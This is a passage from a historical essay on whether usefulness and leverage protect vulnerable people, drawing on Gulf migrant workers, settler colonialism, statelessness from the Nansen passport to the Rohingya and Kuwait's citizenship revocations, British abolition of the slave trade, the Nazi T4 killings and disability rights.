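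So far there is little sign that the abolition has changed much for the least protected workers. In March 2026, Amnesty International interviewed 19 Filipino women who had done domestic work in Saudi Arabia (Beltran 2026, *20-hour days, 2 hours' sleep*). They described confinement, sexual violence and extremely long hours. One, whom Amnesty called Joy, started work at six in the morning and was on duty for 20 hours. Nineteen interviews cannot show how common such treatment is, but Kenyan domestic workers had earlier given Amnesty nearly identical accounts. In May 2026, United Nations experts said that wage theft, unexplained deaths and the retention of identity documents were also continuing (Page 2026, *Saudi Arabia*).

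Complaining has also become more dangerous. Gulf governments arrested more than 1,000 people in 2026 in a crackdown on information about the war with Iran, and police checked phones at random. A restaurant worker in Kuwait who earned 150 dinars a month told Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International that people faced fines of up to 1,000 dinars for having videos of attacks. He said, "I don't post anything." Workers who are afraid to post a video are unlikely to publicise unpaid wages.

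Foreign trade unions can press governments in ways that the workers cannot. A global federation of building workers' unions went to the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, and accused Saudi Arabia, host of the 2034 football World Cup, of serious abuses. In November 2026 the agency closed a complaint against Saudi Arabia after the government reached an agreement with workers' representatives. Amnesty International USA's *Saudi Arabia/UN* (2026) calls the closure premature, and Kunti's *Qatar bis repetita* (2026) compares the agreement to one that Qatar made before its own World Cup. It is too early to know whether the Saudi agreement will change how employers behave.

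Investors and highly skilled professionals have done much better. Since 2018 the Emirates has offered some of them renewable visas for five or ten years, and Saudi Arabia sells permanent residence without a sponsor for about $213,000. Gulf economies need cleaners and builders at least as much as they need bankers, but bankers can choose to work in London or Singapore instead.

### When settlers wanted the land

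Settlers in much of North America and Australia wanted Indigenous people's land far more than their work. The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe argued that this led to a different kind of violence from slavery. Settlers came to stay and could not take over the land while other societies lived on it, so they tried to get rid of those societies by killing people, driving them out, or taking their children and absorbing them into the settler population. Wolfe (2006), in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, called settler colonialism "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal".

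Wolfe contrasted this with the treatment of enslaved Africans. An enslaved woman's children added to her owner's wealth, so slaveholders wanted the enslaved population to grow. Later American racial rules counted anyone with any African ancestor as Black. But mixed ancestry made an Indian less Indian in law, which suited settlers because it reduced the number of people who could claim land.

The Cherokee had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper by the late 1820s. They were productive, but Georgia wanted their territory for white settlers. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The state ignored the ruling, and in 1838 federal troops began forcing about 16,000 Cherokee to move west. Perhaps 4,000 died. Cotton planters later used enslaved people to farm much of the land that Indian nations had lost across the South.

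Many historians think Wolfe separated land and labour too neatly. In Spanish America, conquerors took land but also relied on Indigenous workers. From the 1570s, colonial officials made villages across the Andes send about one man in seven to work in the silver mines at Potosí and elsewhere. Robin Kelley, a historian of Africa and its diaspora, objected in 2017 that Wolfe paid too little attention to southern Africa, where settlers wanted both Africans' land and their labour. Zwiers (2025), in *Settler Colonialism as a Structure?*, makes a similar point about plantations, which often served as outposts for taking new territory. In Java, the Dutch officer Johannes van den Bosch described the land around his estate as empty wilderness while putting local people to work on it.

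Wolfe accepted that settlers had often used Indigenous labour, but thought they cared more about getting the land. This describes Georgia well, but not Peru. California fits neither pattern well, because an 1850 law there let settlers force Native people to work while militias paid by the state killed thousands of them. Some Native Californians had employers who wanted their labour, but this did not protect them from other settlers who wanted them gone.

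The choice of whom to enslave also depended on who could escape. Jean-Baptiste Le Moyne de Bienville, the founder of New Orleans, proposed exchanging captive Indians for Africans enslaved in the Caribbean. The two groups could do much the same work, but each would be easier to hold far from home. Indians could easily run away in Louisiana but not on an island, and he expected fear of the surrounding Indians to keep Africans in Louisiana from trying.

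### Being needed and being able to refuse

Useful people have leverage only if they can refuse to work, because others then have a reason to bargain with them. Usefulness alone gives others a reason to keep them alive and under control. Serfs, enslaved cotton pickers and Gulf housemaids did work that others badly wanted, but employers and governments spent money and passed laws to stop them from refusing to do it.

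The peoples of the Great Lakes had both economic and military leverage for a time. As Richard White recounts in *The Middle Ground* (1991), French and British officials needed them as fur trappers and military allies, and these peoples could take their furs and warriors to the other side. Europeans gave them presents, negotiated with them and sometimes settled killings by Native custom. After the War of 1812 the British largely abandoned these alliances, which left the United States with no serious rival in the region. Within about thirty years it had pushed most of the Indian nations out of Ohio, Indiana and Illinois.

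People whom nobody needs and who have no power to refuse anything are in less danger of bondage, because nobody would pay to hold them. But nobody has an economic reason to keep them alive either. How others treat them may depend on whether they own anything others want and how much it costs to support them. An elderly pauper in an English village owned nothing that her neighbours wanted, and her pension might cost them a shilling or two a week, whereas the Cherokee held about seven million acres that settlers wanted.

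## Stateless people since the First World War

By 1921, well over a million refugees from Russia and the Ottoman Empire were stateless, and several governments were keen to hire them. Their statelessness might not have mattered much if being useful were enough to protect people.

### The Nansen passport

Peter Gatrell (2017) writes in *The Nansen passport* that up to 1.5 million Russians had fled revolution and civil war. Another 300,000 to 400,000 refugees were Armenian survivors of massacres and expulsion in the Ottoman Empire. In late 1921 the Soviet government withdrew citizenship from Russians abroad. Turkey did much the same in 1927 to Armenians who had not returned.

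Statelessness affected Russian refugees' everyday lives because many European countries gave foreigners certain rights only if their own citizens had the same rights in the foreigners' home country (Elizabeth White, *The Legal Status of Russian Refugees, 1921–1936*, 2017). Russian refugees had no government that could offer those rights in return. France temporarily avoided this problem by applying the law of the Russian Empire, which no longer existed, but stopped when it recognised the Soviet Union in 1924.

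The League of Nations made the Norwegian polar explorer Fridtjof Nansen its High Commissioner for Russian Refugees. In 1922 a conference of sixteen governments approved a certificate that became known as the Nansen passport. The League's lawyers and Russian émigré lawyers had drafted a stronger document, which would have let refugees work and move freely, but France had those rights removed. The approved certificate served as identification for a year and helped the holder travel to look for work. It did not entitle the holder to return to the country that had issued it, so other countries hesitated to admit people they could not send back. In 1926 more than twenty states agreed to fix this.

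About 450,000 refugees used Nansen passports, and more than fifty states eventually recognised them. White thinks so many states accepted the scheme because it required little of them. It gave "no rights to the individual refugee, apart from the right to be recognised". Some governments issued the passports only to refugees who promised to leave, and Estonia refused to accept them.

Demand for labour helped refugees gain admission. France needed men to rebuild after the war, and Czechoslovakia wanted workers for its farms and the Škoda engineering works. In 1922 Fridtjof Nansen, the League of Nations' High Commissioner for Refugees, arranged for 5,000 refugees to go to Bulgaria to build railways. By 1925 the Bulgarian government was calling Russian and Armenian refugees a danger to "production and social peace", and the International Labour Organization moved about 2,000 Russians out of the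 country, mainly to France. During the Depression, France capped the share of foreigners that employers could hire and ordered many foreigners to leave. French courts repeatedly jailed stateless people for disobeying expulsion orders, although no other country would let them in.

### Denaturalisation and the Evian conference

In July 1933 the Nazi government gave itself the power to revoke the citizenship of people naturalised since the end of the First World War, a measure aimed mainly at Jews from Eastern Europe. It could also take citizenship from Germans abroad whom it considered disloyal. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 reduced German Jews to "subjects" without political rights. Under a decree of November 1941, Jews lost their nationality and property when they moved abroad. The government counted deportation as moving, so Jews deported to ghettos in occupied Eastern Europe could become stateless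 when they crossed the border.

Other governments tried to avoid responsibility for the victims of Nazi persecution. In March 1938 Poland passed a law that let it withdraw citizenship from Poles who had lived abroad for more than five years, because it feared that Polish Jews would return from Austria, which Germany had just annexed. In October, before Poland could finish withdrawing citizenship, Germany rounded up about 17,000 Polish Jews and forced them across the border. Poland held thousands of them for months in and around the border town of Zbąszyń.

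In July 1938, delegates from 32 countries met at Evian in France to discuss refugees from Germany and Austria. President Franklin Roosevelt had called the conference but promised that no country would have to change its immigration laws. Most delegates expressed sympathy but explained why their countries could take few or no more people. Several Latin American governments said they wanted farmers rather than traders or professionals. The Dominican Republic offered up to 100,000 places, but fewer than a thousand refugees settled there.

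Many of the people these governments turned away were highly skilled. Their skills were sometimes the reason for keeping them out, since doctors' associations in Britain and elsewhere did not want the competition. Germany also confiscated most of what emigrants owned, so even families that had been rich arrived poor.

### Nationality and survival in the Holocaust

The historian Timothy Snyder argued in *Black Earth* (2015) that Jews were most likely to die where the state that should have protected them no longer existed. Understanding Society's *Snyder’s big idea about genocide* (2021) describes his comparison of Denmark with Estonia, both of which Germany occupied. In Denmark, the head of the Gestapo had to deal with a working government, political parties and a police force he could not rely on, and nearly all the country's Jews survived. The Soviet Union had already abolished the Estonian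 state when the Germans arrived, and almost all the Jews who had stayed there were killed.

Snyder's critics think he overstates this. A review in The American Interest, *Black Earth* (2016), calls his answers speculative, and The Forward's *Did Dismantling of States Make the Worst of the Holocaust a Reality?* objects that he pays little attention to how virulent antisemitism was. Denmark also had only about 7,500 Jews, and most of them could escape to neutral Sweden by boat.

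A comparison within one country avoids some of these problems. About three-quarters of the Jews in France survived, but among French nationals the figure was close to 90 percent, according to the historian Jacques Semelin. The Vichy government, which collaborated with Germany, ran its own denaturalisation programme. As Zalc (2020) explains in *Discretionary Power in the Hands of an Authoritarian State*, a law of July 1940 let it review everyone naturalised since 1927. About 15,000 people lost their nationality, and Rosenberg (2018) reports that more than 7,000 of them were Jewish. But in August 1943 Vichy refused a German demand to denaturalise Jews collectively. Historians disagree about whether it wanted to protect French Jews or only its own authority. Either way, the Germans evidently saw French nationality as an obstacle.

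Bulgaria, a German ally, treated Jewish citizens and non-citizens even more differently. In March 1943 it deported 11,343 Jews from the Greek and Yugoslav lands it had occupied, where it had given citizenship to most other residents but not to Jews. Nearly all of those deported died at Treblinka. Bulgaria had also agreed to deport Jews from Sofia, but it cancelled the plan after members of parliament, intellectuals and the Orthodox Church protested, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's article *Bulgaria*.

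These groups differed in more than citizenship. French-born Jews tended to have more money and more non-Jewish friends who could hide them, and they spoke without a foreign accent. Bulgarian Jews were the colleagues and constituents of the people who protested, while hardly anyone in Sofia knew the Jews of occupied Thrace.

In Amsterdam, stateless Jews were slightly more likely to survive the Holocaust than Dutch Jews. Tammes (2017), in *Surviving the Holocaust*, followed 75,512 Jews who had registered there in 1941. For otherwise similar people, the estimated chance of survival was 29.4 percent for the stateless and 24.4 percent for Dutch nationals. Being born abroad raised the chance further, and having a non-Jewish spouse raised it to 63.3 percent. Most stateless Jews in Amsterdam had once been German. They may have understood the danger earlier, and refugees from Germany held posts on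 the Jewish Council and in the Westerbork transit camp that let them delay their own deportation.

Dutch citizenship gave little protection by then, because the government had fled to London and German officials ran the country. That partly fits Snyder's argument, but the Dutch civil service had stayed in place and helped to register Jews, so surviving institutions do not always protect people.

Foreign nationality protected some Jews, as it protected the enemy aliens Arendt described. Germany interned many Jews with British or American passports instead of sending them to death camps, because it hoped to exchange them for Germans in Allied hands. Some Polish Jews at Vittel, an internment camp in France, held passports obtained from Latin American consuls. When it became doubtful whether the issuing countries would honour these passports, the Germans sent more than 200 of the holders to Auschwitz.

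### The right to a nationality

Under Article 15 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, everyone has the right to a nationality and nobody may be arbitrarily deprived of one, but the article does not specify which state has to provide it. A person whom every state rejects can therefore have the right without being able to claim it from any particular state.

The 1954 Convention relating to the Status of Stateless Persons defines a stateless person as someone whom no state considers a national under its law. States that join must give stateless people access to courts and primary schooling, and must issue identity papers to those without a travel document. Many of the other protections, including those on work and expulsion, cover only people who are in the country lawfully. Governments must make naturalisation easier "as far as possible" but do not have to grant it.

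The 1961 Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness is meant to prevent people from becoming stateless. A state must give its nationality to anyone born on its territory who would otherwise have none, either at birth or later on application. It may not withdraw nationality on racial, ethnic, religious or political grounds. It usually may not make a person stateless for other reasons either, except for fraud and, in some countries, conduct that seriously harms the state.

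About a hundred states have joined the 1954 convention, and about eighty have joined the 1961 convention. Neither treaty created a committee that a stateless person can complain to. One state can take another to the International Court of Justice over a dispute about either treaty, but it seldom has much reason to, as with other human rights treaties.

The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, estimated in *Global Trends* (2026) that 4.5 million people were stateless at the end of 2025. Seven in ten of them lived in four countries: Bangladesh (1.2 million), Côte d'Ivoire (931,000), Thailand (610,800) and Myanmar (519,600). Of the four, only Côte d'Ivoire has joined the two conventions on statelessness. The true total is probably much higher, because many governments do not count stateless people, and people without papers often avoid officials. The figure also leaves out most stateless Palestinians,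 who come under a different UN agency. During 2025, 46,100 stateless people gained a nationality, about 1% of those counted.

### The Rohingya

The Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people from Rakhine state in western Myanmar, make up 41 percent of the stateless people in UNHCR's count. Myanmar's 1982 citizenship law reserved full citizenship mainly for ethnic groups that the government believed had settled there before 1823, the year before Britain began its conquest. The government left the Rohingya off its list of these groups. Some could have qualified for a lesser form of citizenship by proving that their families had arrived before independence in 1948, but few had the documents.

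Persecution of the Rohingya had started earlier. In 1978 the army and immigration officials drove about 200,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh, though most returned soon afterwards. In later decades, soldiers forced Rohingya villagers to carry supplies and build roads. Many Rohingya could still vote in 2010 with temporary identity cards, but the government cancelled the cards in 2015 and shut their holders out of that year's election.

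In August 2017, after attacks by a Rohingya armed group, Myanmar's army began what it called clearance operations. Soldiers killed and raped civilians and burned villages, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh (UN News, 2026). The Gambia, a small West African country with no direct stake in the conflict, sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice in 2019 on behalf of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation.

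On 19 November 2026 the court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. It had never before found a state guilty of the crime, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). The judges accepted evidence that Myanmar's forces had killed about 10,000 Rohingya. They ordered Myanmar to let the refugees return safely, pay compensation and investigate the killers. They also found that Myanmar had broken the court's 2020 order to preserve evidence, according to *ICJ*, by the UN's investigators for Myanmar (IIMM).

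If Myanmar disobeys, the court can only report this to the UN Security Council, where China and Russia have vetoes and have often shielded Myanmar. A rebel group, the Arakan Army, took over northern Rakhine in 2024, so the government might be unable to bring the refugees home even if it wanted to. About 1.2 million Rohingya are still in Bangladesh, mostly in crowded camps, and the authorities there severely restrict their work.

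In early 2024, Myanmar's army was losing ground to the rebels and needed soldiers. Human Rights Watch reported that the army abducted more than a thousand stateless Rohingya men and boys who had stayed in the country and made them fight, under a conscription law that applied only to citizens.

### Kuwait's Bidoon and its new stateless people

Kuwait has had a large stateless population, the Bidoon (Arabic for "without"), since it became independent in 1961. They number roughly 100,000 and are mainly descendants of people, many of them nomads, who did not register as citizens when the state drew up its lists. In the 1980s they made up most of the ordinary soldiers and police, according to a 1995 Human Rights Watch report. In 1986, while they were still serving, the government began to bar Bidoon families from state schools and other public services. After Iraq's occupation ended in 1991, the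 government dismissed most Bidoon soldiers and accused many of collaborating.

In 2024 Kuwait also began taking citizenship away on a large scale. The emir dissolved parliament that May and suspended parts of the constitution, and withdrawals rose quickly from October. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait is stripping its people of citizenship at an unprecedented rate* cites a count of 71,059 cases in the official gazette by 15 April 2026. ADHRB's *Kuwait’s citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026) puts that at about 4.6 percent of citizens, and cites an estimate of 250,000 to 300,000 people affected, including relatives. bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026) gives a lower count of just over 50,000 since September 2024. The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2000 people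 in latest crackdown* (2026) reports that the government withdrew citizenship from another 2,192 people in June 2026 without publishing its legal grounds.

Kuwait's government says it is stripping people of their nationality to correct forged records and enforce its ban on dual nationality. But most of the people affected are foreign-born wives of Kuwaitis, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights report *Regression of rights escalates amid wide ongoing campaign of stripping of nationalities*. Many had given up their original nationality to become Kuwaiti because of that ban, so losing the new one left them stateless. They can appeal to a grievance committee, but it is not independent of the government.

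Skill and service have done little to protect people from losing citizenship. Kuwait revoked the citizenship of about 681 people who had received it for merit, including Muthana Al-Sartawi, a surgeon who had patented a technique for knee replacements, according to GCHR's *Citizens rights continue to deteriorate as government escalates stripping of nationality*. Kuwait has also used this power against opponents. In May 2026 it stripped citizenship from the father and brothers of Fawaz Al-Kathiri, an exiled critic who had lost his own a year earlier. He said they had never been naturalised and held no other nationality, according to GCHR's *Citizenship as a political weapon* (2026).

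Like German Jews in the 1930s, all these people were citizens until their government took their citizenship away. Kuwait had just closed its parliament, which might have tried to stop the government from doing this.

### How some stateless people gained a nationality

Many Makonde came to Kenya from Mozambique in the 1930s and later to work on sisal and sugar plantations. Their work did not give them citizenship, and for decades they could not legally vote, own land or get a regular job. In October 2016 about 300 of them set out for Nairobi with the help of human rights groups. President Uhuru Kenyatta met them, apologised for the delay and ordered officials to give them identity cards within two months. Kenya later recognised the Makonde as its forty-third tribe and granted citizenship to other small stateless groups.

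Recognising the Makonde required little of the government, the march attracted good publicity and no powerful group objected. These factors probably helped more than the election Kenyatta faced the next year. New citizens who were grateful to him could vote in it, but there were only a few thousand Makonde, too few to matter much nationally.

Statelessness in Kyrgyzstan was mainly a paperwork problem. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, many people there had only Soviet passports, which soon became worthless, or had married across borders that had not previously mattered. From 2014, officials and volunteer lawyers travelled to remote villages, sometimes on horseback, to find these people and complete their files. More than 13,000 people gained a nationality, and in July 2019 Kyrgyzstan became the first country to announce that it had resolved all its known cases of statelessness. The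 government had no dispute with most of these people, and UNHCR helped it resolve their cases.

The Biharis, an Urdu-speaking community in Bangladesh, largely sided with Pakistan in the war of 1971, and many then lived in camps for decades. In 2008 the High Court ruled that those who had been children in 1971 or were born later were citizens and could vote. The government accepted the ruling, and most of the community of about 300,000 gained recognition as citizens. The Biharis had little leverage, but they had lawyers, a clear claim under existing law and a government that obeyed its judges. The Rohingya in Bangladesh have no comparable claim to citizenship there.

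### Lost membership, lost leverage or hostility

Stateless people's loss of usefulness does not explain much of this history. Kuwait turned against the Bidoon while it relied on them to staff its army, and Myanmar's soldiers exploited the Rohingya for their labour before driving most of them out. Like migrants in the Gulf, stateless workers are often useful but have little bargaining power.

Hostility explains the worst treatment better than statelessness does. The Rohingya suffered a mass expulsion four years before the 1982 citizenship law, and the Nazis persecuted German Jews before taking their nationality. Stateless people in Kyrgyzstan, where officials bore them little ill will, had trouble getting pensions and passports but did not face mass expulsion. Still, losing citizenship matters in its own right, because it removes obstacles to a hostile government, such as votes and embassies.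 Such obstacles probably help explain why Jews with French nationality survived at a higher rate in wartime France than foreign Jews, although nobody can say how much.

Governments sometimes take citizenship away from a group because it has too much leverage. In 1948 newly independent Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, denied citizenship to most of its roughly 700,000 Hill Country Tamils, whose ancestors had come from India to work on British plantations. They picked the tea that was the country's main export. Many had also voted for the government's opponents in 1947, and Sinhalese politicians feared their influence. Without citizenship, they lost the vote but remained as plantation workers.

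The same workers later used their position to win back some of what they had lost. India agreed to take several hundred thousand of them, and many left. In 1986 the main plantation union organised mass prayers during working hours, which slowed tea production, and the government promised citizenship to 94,000 people. As more Hill Country Tamils became voters, the union's leaders gained seats in parliament that both main parties needed. In 2003 parliament voted unanimously to give citizenship to those still stateless, and about 190,000 people obtained it within ten days.

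## Protection gained by people with little power of their own

The Hill Country Tamils won citizenship partly because they could slow the tea harvest. An African captive on a slave ship bound for Brazil in 1845 had no leverage over Britain, yet the Royal Navy kept about thirty ships off West Africa to free captives like him. If leverage explains all protection, someone else must have used leverage on his behalf.

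### What it cost Britain to fight the slave trade

Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, when British ships were carrying about half of all the captives taken across the Atlantic. Traders from other countries took over the business. For the next sixty years, Britain bribed, pressured and occasionally attacked other governments to make them end the trade. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that this campaign, together with freeing the slaves in Britain's own colonies, cost 1.78 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. About 5,000 British people also died, mostly of disease. By comparison, rich countries' untied development aid, which recipients can spend wherever they like, averaged 0.23 percent of national income between 1975 and 1996.

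Kaufmann and Pape reached their figure by adding up yearly losses:

| Loss | Percent of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| The slave trade itself, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
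| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |

These items add up to 1.95, but the published total matches their sum without the exports to West Africa, perhaps because those exports overlap with supplies to slave traders.

The government spent only 0.14 percent of national income directly. Most of the rest of the estimated cost is trade that Britain might otherwise have had, and the article doesn't show how the separate items were calculated. Merchants who gave up slaving could use their ships and money for something else, and some of what consumers overpaid for sugar went to British planters. So the true cost was probably lower than the estimate, but it was still large, and people knew about it. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose sales in Africa.

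### Whether slavery was already failing

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams, later prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued that Britain turned against slavery because its West Indian sugar colonies were in decline, which would make ending it much less of a sacrifice. Industrialists had less use for the colonies and resented paying high prices for their protected sugar. Williams thought humanitarian campaigners mattered but succeeded because economic interests had moved in the same direction.

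Seymour Drescher, in *Econocide* (1977), replied that slavery was still valuable to Britain in 1807 and that public pressure forced the government to damage its own economy. The figures mostly support him. British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Their output fell by nearly a quarter over the 35 years after abolition, while output in rival slave economies more than tripled. Most of the decline therefore came after abolition and partly because of it.

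A reviewer in The New York Review of Books judged that Drescher had undercut a vital part of Williams's thesis, but thought he should have distinguished the colonies' profits more clearly from their structural weaknesses. Ryden, in *Does Decline Make Sense?*, argues that the planters were in real trouble by 1807 because a sugar glut had pushed down prices. The glut may help explain why abolition passed when it did, but not why Britain policed other countries' ships for decades afterwards. Gwee and Tan studied parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and found that members voted to continue them mainly out of principled opposition to the slave trade, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025).

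### The voters behind abolition

William Wilberforce, who led the campaign against the slave trade in Parliament, could count on only about thirty committed members of the House of Commons. Most of the pressure came from outside Parliament. About 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade in 1791–92, and nearly 1.5 million signed petitions against slavery in 1833, almost twice the number of voters in Britain.

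The antislavery movement's core supporters were Protestant Dissenters, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers. Kaufmann and Pape argue that they cared less about Africans as equals than about sin at home. Many believed that God would punish England for slavery. They also saw the planters as part of the same corrupt establishment that barred Dissenters from universities and public offices. If this is right, people can make large sacrifices for distant strangers without thinking especially well of them.

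Dissenters also made up about 21 percent of the electorate after the Reform Act of 1832, more than the usual gap between the two main parties. When a Whig government tried to admit cheaper slave-grown sugar in 1841, 33 of its own members abandoned it and the government fell. Few Dissenters could vote in 1807, but conservatives also had reason to accept abolition because it let them respond to a popular demand without reforming Parliament, and most of the cost fell on planters overseas.

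The abolitionists lost when enough other voters wanted something different. In 1846 Parliament agreed to tax foreign and colonial sugar equally, and demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba rose sharply. By the late 1840s, traders were shipping more than 78,000 captives a year from West Africa, close to the record.

### Revolts in Haiti and Jamaica

Enslaved people also supplied some of the power behind abolition. The revolt that began in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, in 1791 destroyed the richest sugar colony in the Caribbean. At first it probably delayed British abolition, since British planters profited from the loss of their main rival and conservatives came to fear any reform. But thousands of British soldiers died trying to conquer the colony, and abolitionists could argue that bringing more captives to the British islands would risk a similar revolt there.

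Tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831. Planters' militias killed hundreds of Black people, burned Methodist and Baptist churches, and tried to court-martial two missionaries. The news disgusted much of the British public shortly before the election of 1832. Thomas Buxton, who had succeeded Wilberforce, warned the Commons that civil war would break out in the colonies unless Parliament abolished slavery. Williams also thought that by 1833 Britain could only choose between emancipation from above and emancipation from below.

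The revolts probably hastened emancipation in the British colonies. They do much less to explain the naval patrols, because captives on their way to Cuba or Brazil could not threaten Britain. The patrols are therefore the strongest evidence in this history that people will pay to protect others who have no leverage over them.

Parliament's 1833 act abolishing slavery gave slave owners £20 million in compensation and gave the people they had enslaved nothing. Most former slaves also had to go on working for their owners as "apprentices" until another wave of petitions ended the scheme in 1838. Most abolitionists opposed the compensation, but a Parliament full of property owners did not want to set a precedent for taking property without paying for it.

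### The Nazi killing of disabled people

In *Permitting the Destruction of Life Unworthy of Living* (1920), the jurist Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche argued that German law should allow the killing of some people whose lives they considered to have lost all value to themselves and to society. Binding contrasted the deaths of young men in the First World War with the care asylums gave to patients whose lives he considered worse than worthless. He ruled out killing anyone who wanted to live. Hoche said that people he called "mentally dead" could not want anything, so killing them would violate no claim of theirs.

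Hoche also made an economic argument. He asked German institutions for their costs and calculated that caring for each "idiot" cost 1,300 marks a year, or 26 to 39 million marks for the 20,000 to 30,000 people in care. He called them *Ballastexistenzen*, rendered as "human ballast" in Lifton's *The Nazi Doctors*. In *Die Freigabe der Vernichtung lebensunwerten Lebens*, he wrote that the question had not been urgent while Germany was prosperous. Buchanan and Powell's theory that concern for the weak is a luxury good would predict this kind of argument after a lost war.

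*Life Unworthy of Life*, another part of Lifton's book, reports that most German psychiatrists did not accept the proposal before the Nazis took power. But some parents were more receptive. In the early 1920s, the head of an institution in Saxony asked parents whether they would agree to a painless death for their child if experts found the child's condition incurable. *The Extermination of Mentally Ill and Handicapped People Under National Socialist Rule* (Hohendorf, 2016) reports that 119 said yes and 43 said no. Relatives can be powerful allies, but these answers show that disabled people could not always rely on them.

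In autumn 1939, Hitler secretly authorised doctors to kill institutional patients, in a programme known as T4. Institutions filled in a form for each patient, and doctors who had never met the patients used the forms to choose whom to kill. Researchers later examined about 30,000 victims' files and found that failure to do productive work was the decisive criterion. Officials also deferred the cases of war veterans for political reasons. This is some of the best evidence for the leverage view, because patients who were useful, or whose deaths might anger soldiers, had a better chance of surviving. But T4 killed Jewish patients whether or not they could work.

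T4 staff gassed 70,273 people between January 1940 and August 1941. USHMM's *Nazi "Euthanasia" Program* puts the death toll for all phases of the programme at 250,000, while Hohendorf estimates 300,000.

Relatives began to protest when they received ashes and implausible death certificates, but many had no power to stop the killing. Anna Wödl in Vienna tried to save her six-year-old son Alfred, but staff at the Spiegelgrund clinic murdered him in February 1941, according to DÖW's *Nazi Medicine*.

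Bishop von Galen of Münster, a Catholic, had more influence. In August 1941, he reminded his congregation that murder was still a capital crime and said he had reported the planned killings to the public prosecutor without getting an answer (*Sermon Delivered by Bishop Clemens August Count of Galen*). He warned that if the state could kill people for being unproductive, it could also kill worn-out workers and wounded soldiers.

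One Nazi official wanted to hang Bishop von Galen for his 1941 sermon condemning the killing of people with disabilities. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, feared that hanging him would cost the regime the support of Münster, and perhaps all of Westphalia, during the war, according to letters published with *Excerpt from Bishop von Galen's Sermon* (1941). Hitler left Galen alone and ordered a halt to T4, the killing program, on 24 August. The regime did persecute lower-ranking priests who read out the sermon, according to USHMM's *German Bishop Condemns the Killing of People with Disabilities*.

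The protests may not have been the only reason for the halt. T4 had just reached its quota of 70,000, and most of its staff then moved on to the murder of Jews (The Conversation, 2023). Doctors and nurses went on killing patients with drugs and starvation until the end of the war, so the halt mostly made the killing less visible. Galen took a serious risk for people who could do nothing for him, but he survived because the regime needed Catholic soldiers and their families.

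### Disability rights after the war

Disabled people gained much more in countries where they and their relatives could sue, protest and vote. When a parents' association sued Pennsylvania in 1971, many US states still let schools turn away children whom officials considered uneducable. The association won a settlement that opened Pennsylvania's schools to children with intellectual disabilities. In 1975, after finding that about a million disabled children were getting no public schooling, Congress required every state that took federal funds for special education to educate all disabled children.

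Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 barred discrimination against disabled people in any programme that received federal money. Surprisingly, hardly anyone had asked for it. The sociologist Richard Scotch found, in *From Good Will to Civil Rights* (1984), that Senate aides had copied the wording from a civil rights law and that Congress barely discussed it. But the section had little effect until the government issued regulations, which officials delayed for almost four years, partly because of the cost of altering buildings and buses.

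In April 1977, disabled protesters occupied federal offices in several cities to demand that the government issue disability rights regulations. In Washington, officials blocked food from coming in, and the sit-in ended after about a day. In San Francisco, more than a hundred people stayed for over three weeks, though some risked their health by going without their usual care. The Black Panther Party brought hot meals, the mayor sent mattresses, and a machinists' union helped a delegation get around Washington. The government issued the regulations on 28 April. The protesters could not shut down anything the country relied on, and their power came mainly from publicity and from officials' reluctance to let the public see police dragging people out of wheelchairs.

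The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 extended the ban on discrimination against disabled people to private employers, shops and transport. Businesses had to pay for ramps and other adjustments unless the burden was too great, and some business groups objected. The House still passed its version by 403 votes to 20. Activists had organised for years, and in March 1990 dozens of them left their wheelchairs and crawled up the Capitol steps.

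Many of the act's leading supporters also had a disability or a disabled relative. Senator Lowell Weicker, who introduced the first version, had a son with Down's syndrome, and Senator Tom Harkin had a deaf brother. Congressman Tony Coelho had epilepsy, and Senator Bob Dole had lost the use of his right arm in the Second World War. Disability affects rich and poor families in both parties, so powerful people are more likely to have a disabled relative than, for example, a stateless one. These personal ties probably explain the act's large majority better than the votes of disabled people alone. The case also resembles Vanderschraaf's game, since anyone can become disabled and want the law's protection.

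War veterans contributed less to disabled people's rights than people often suppose. They helped establish the idea that the state owed disabled people something, and the United States offered job training to disabled veterans in 1918, two years before disabled civilians. But Germany also paid generous pensions to disabled veterans after the First World War, and the Nazis later spared many veterans while killing other disabled people. Sweden, which had fought no war since 1814, gave severely disabled people a legal right to personal assistants in 1994.

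The United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2006. Disabled people's organisations helped to draft it, under the slogan "Nothing about us without us". Nearly every country has since joined, but the United States has not. In 2012, former senator Bob Dole came to the Senate in a wheelchair to support the treaty, but it fell five votes short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

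Legal rights have also not guaranteed that disabled people can find work. Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Angrist found in 2001 that employment fell sharply among disabled men, and among disabled women under 40, after the Americans with Disabilities Act took effect. They thought employers had avoided hiring people who would be expensive to accommodate or dismiss, though other economists dispute this. If Acemoglu and Angrist were right, the act protected disabled people best in areas of life that didn't depend on an employer choosing to hire them.

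### Children and adult workers

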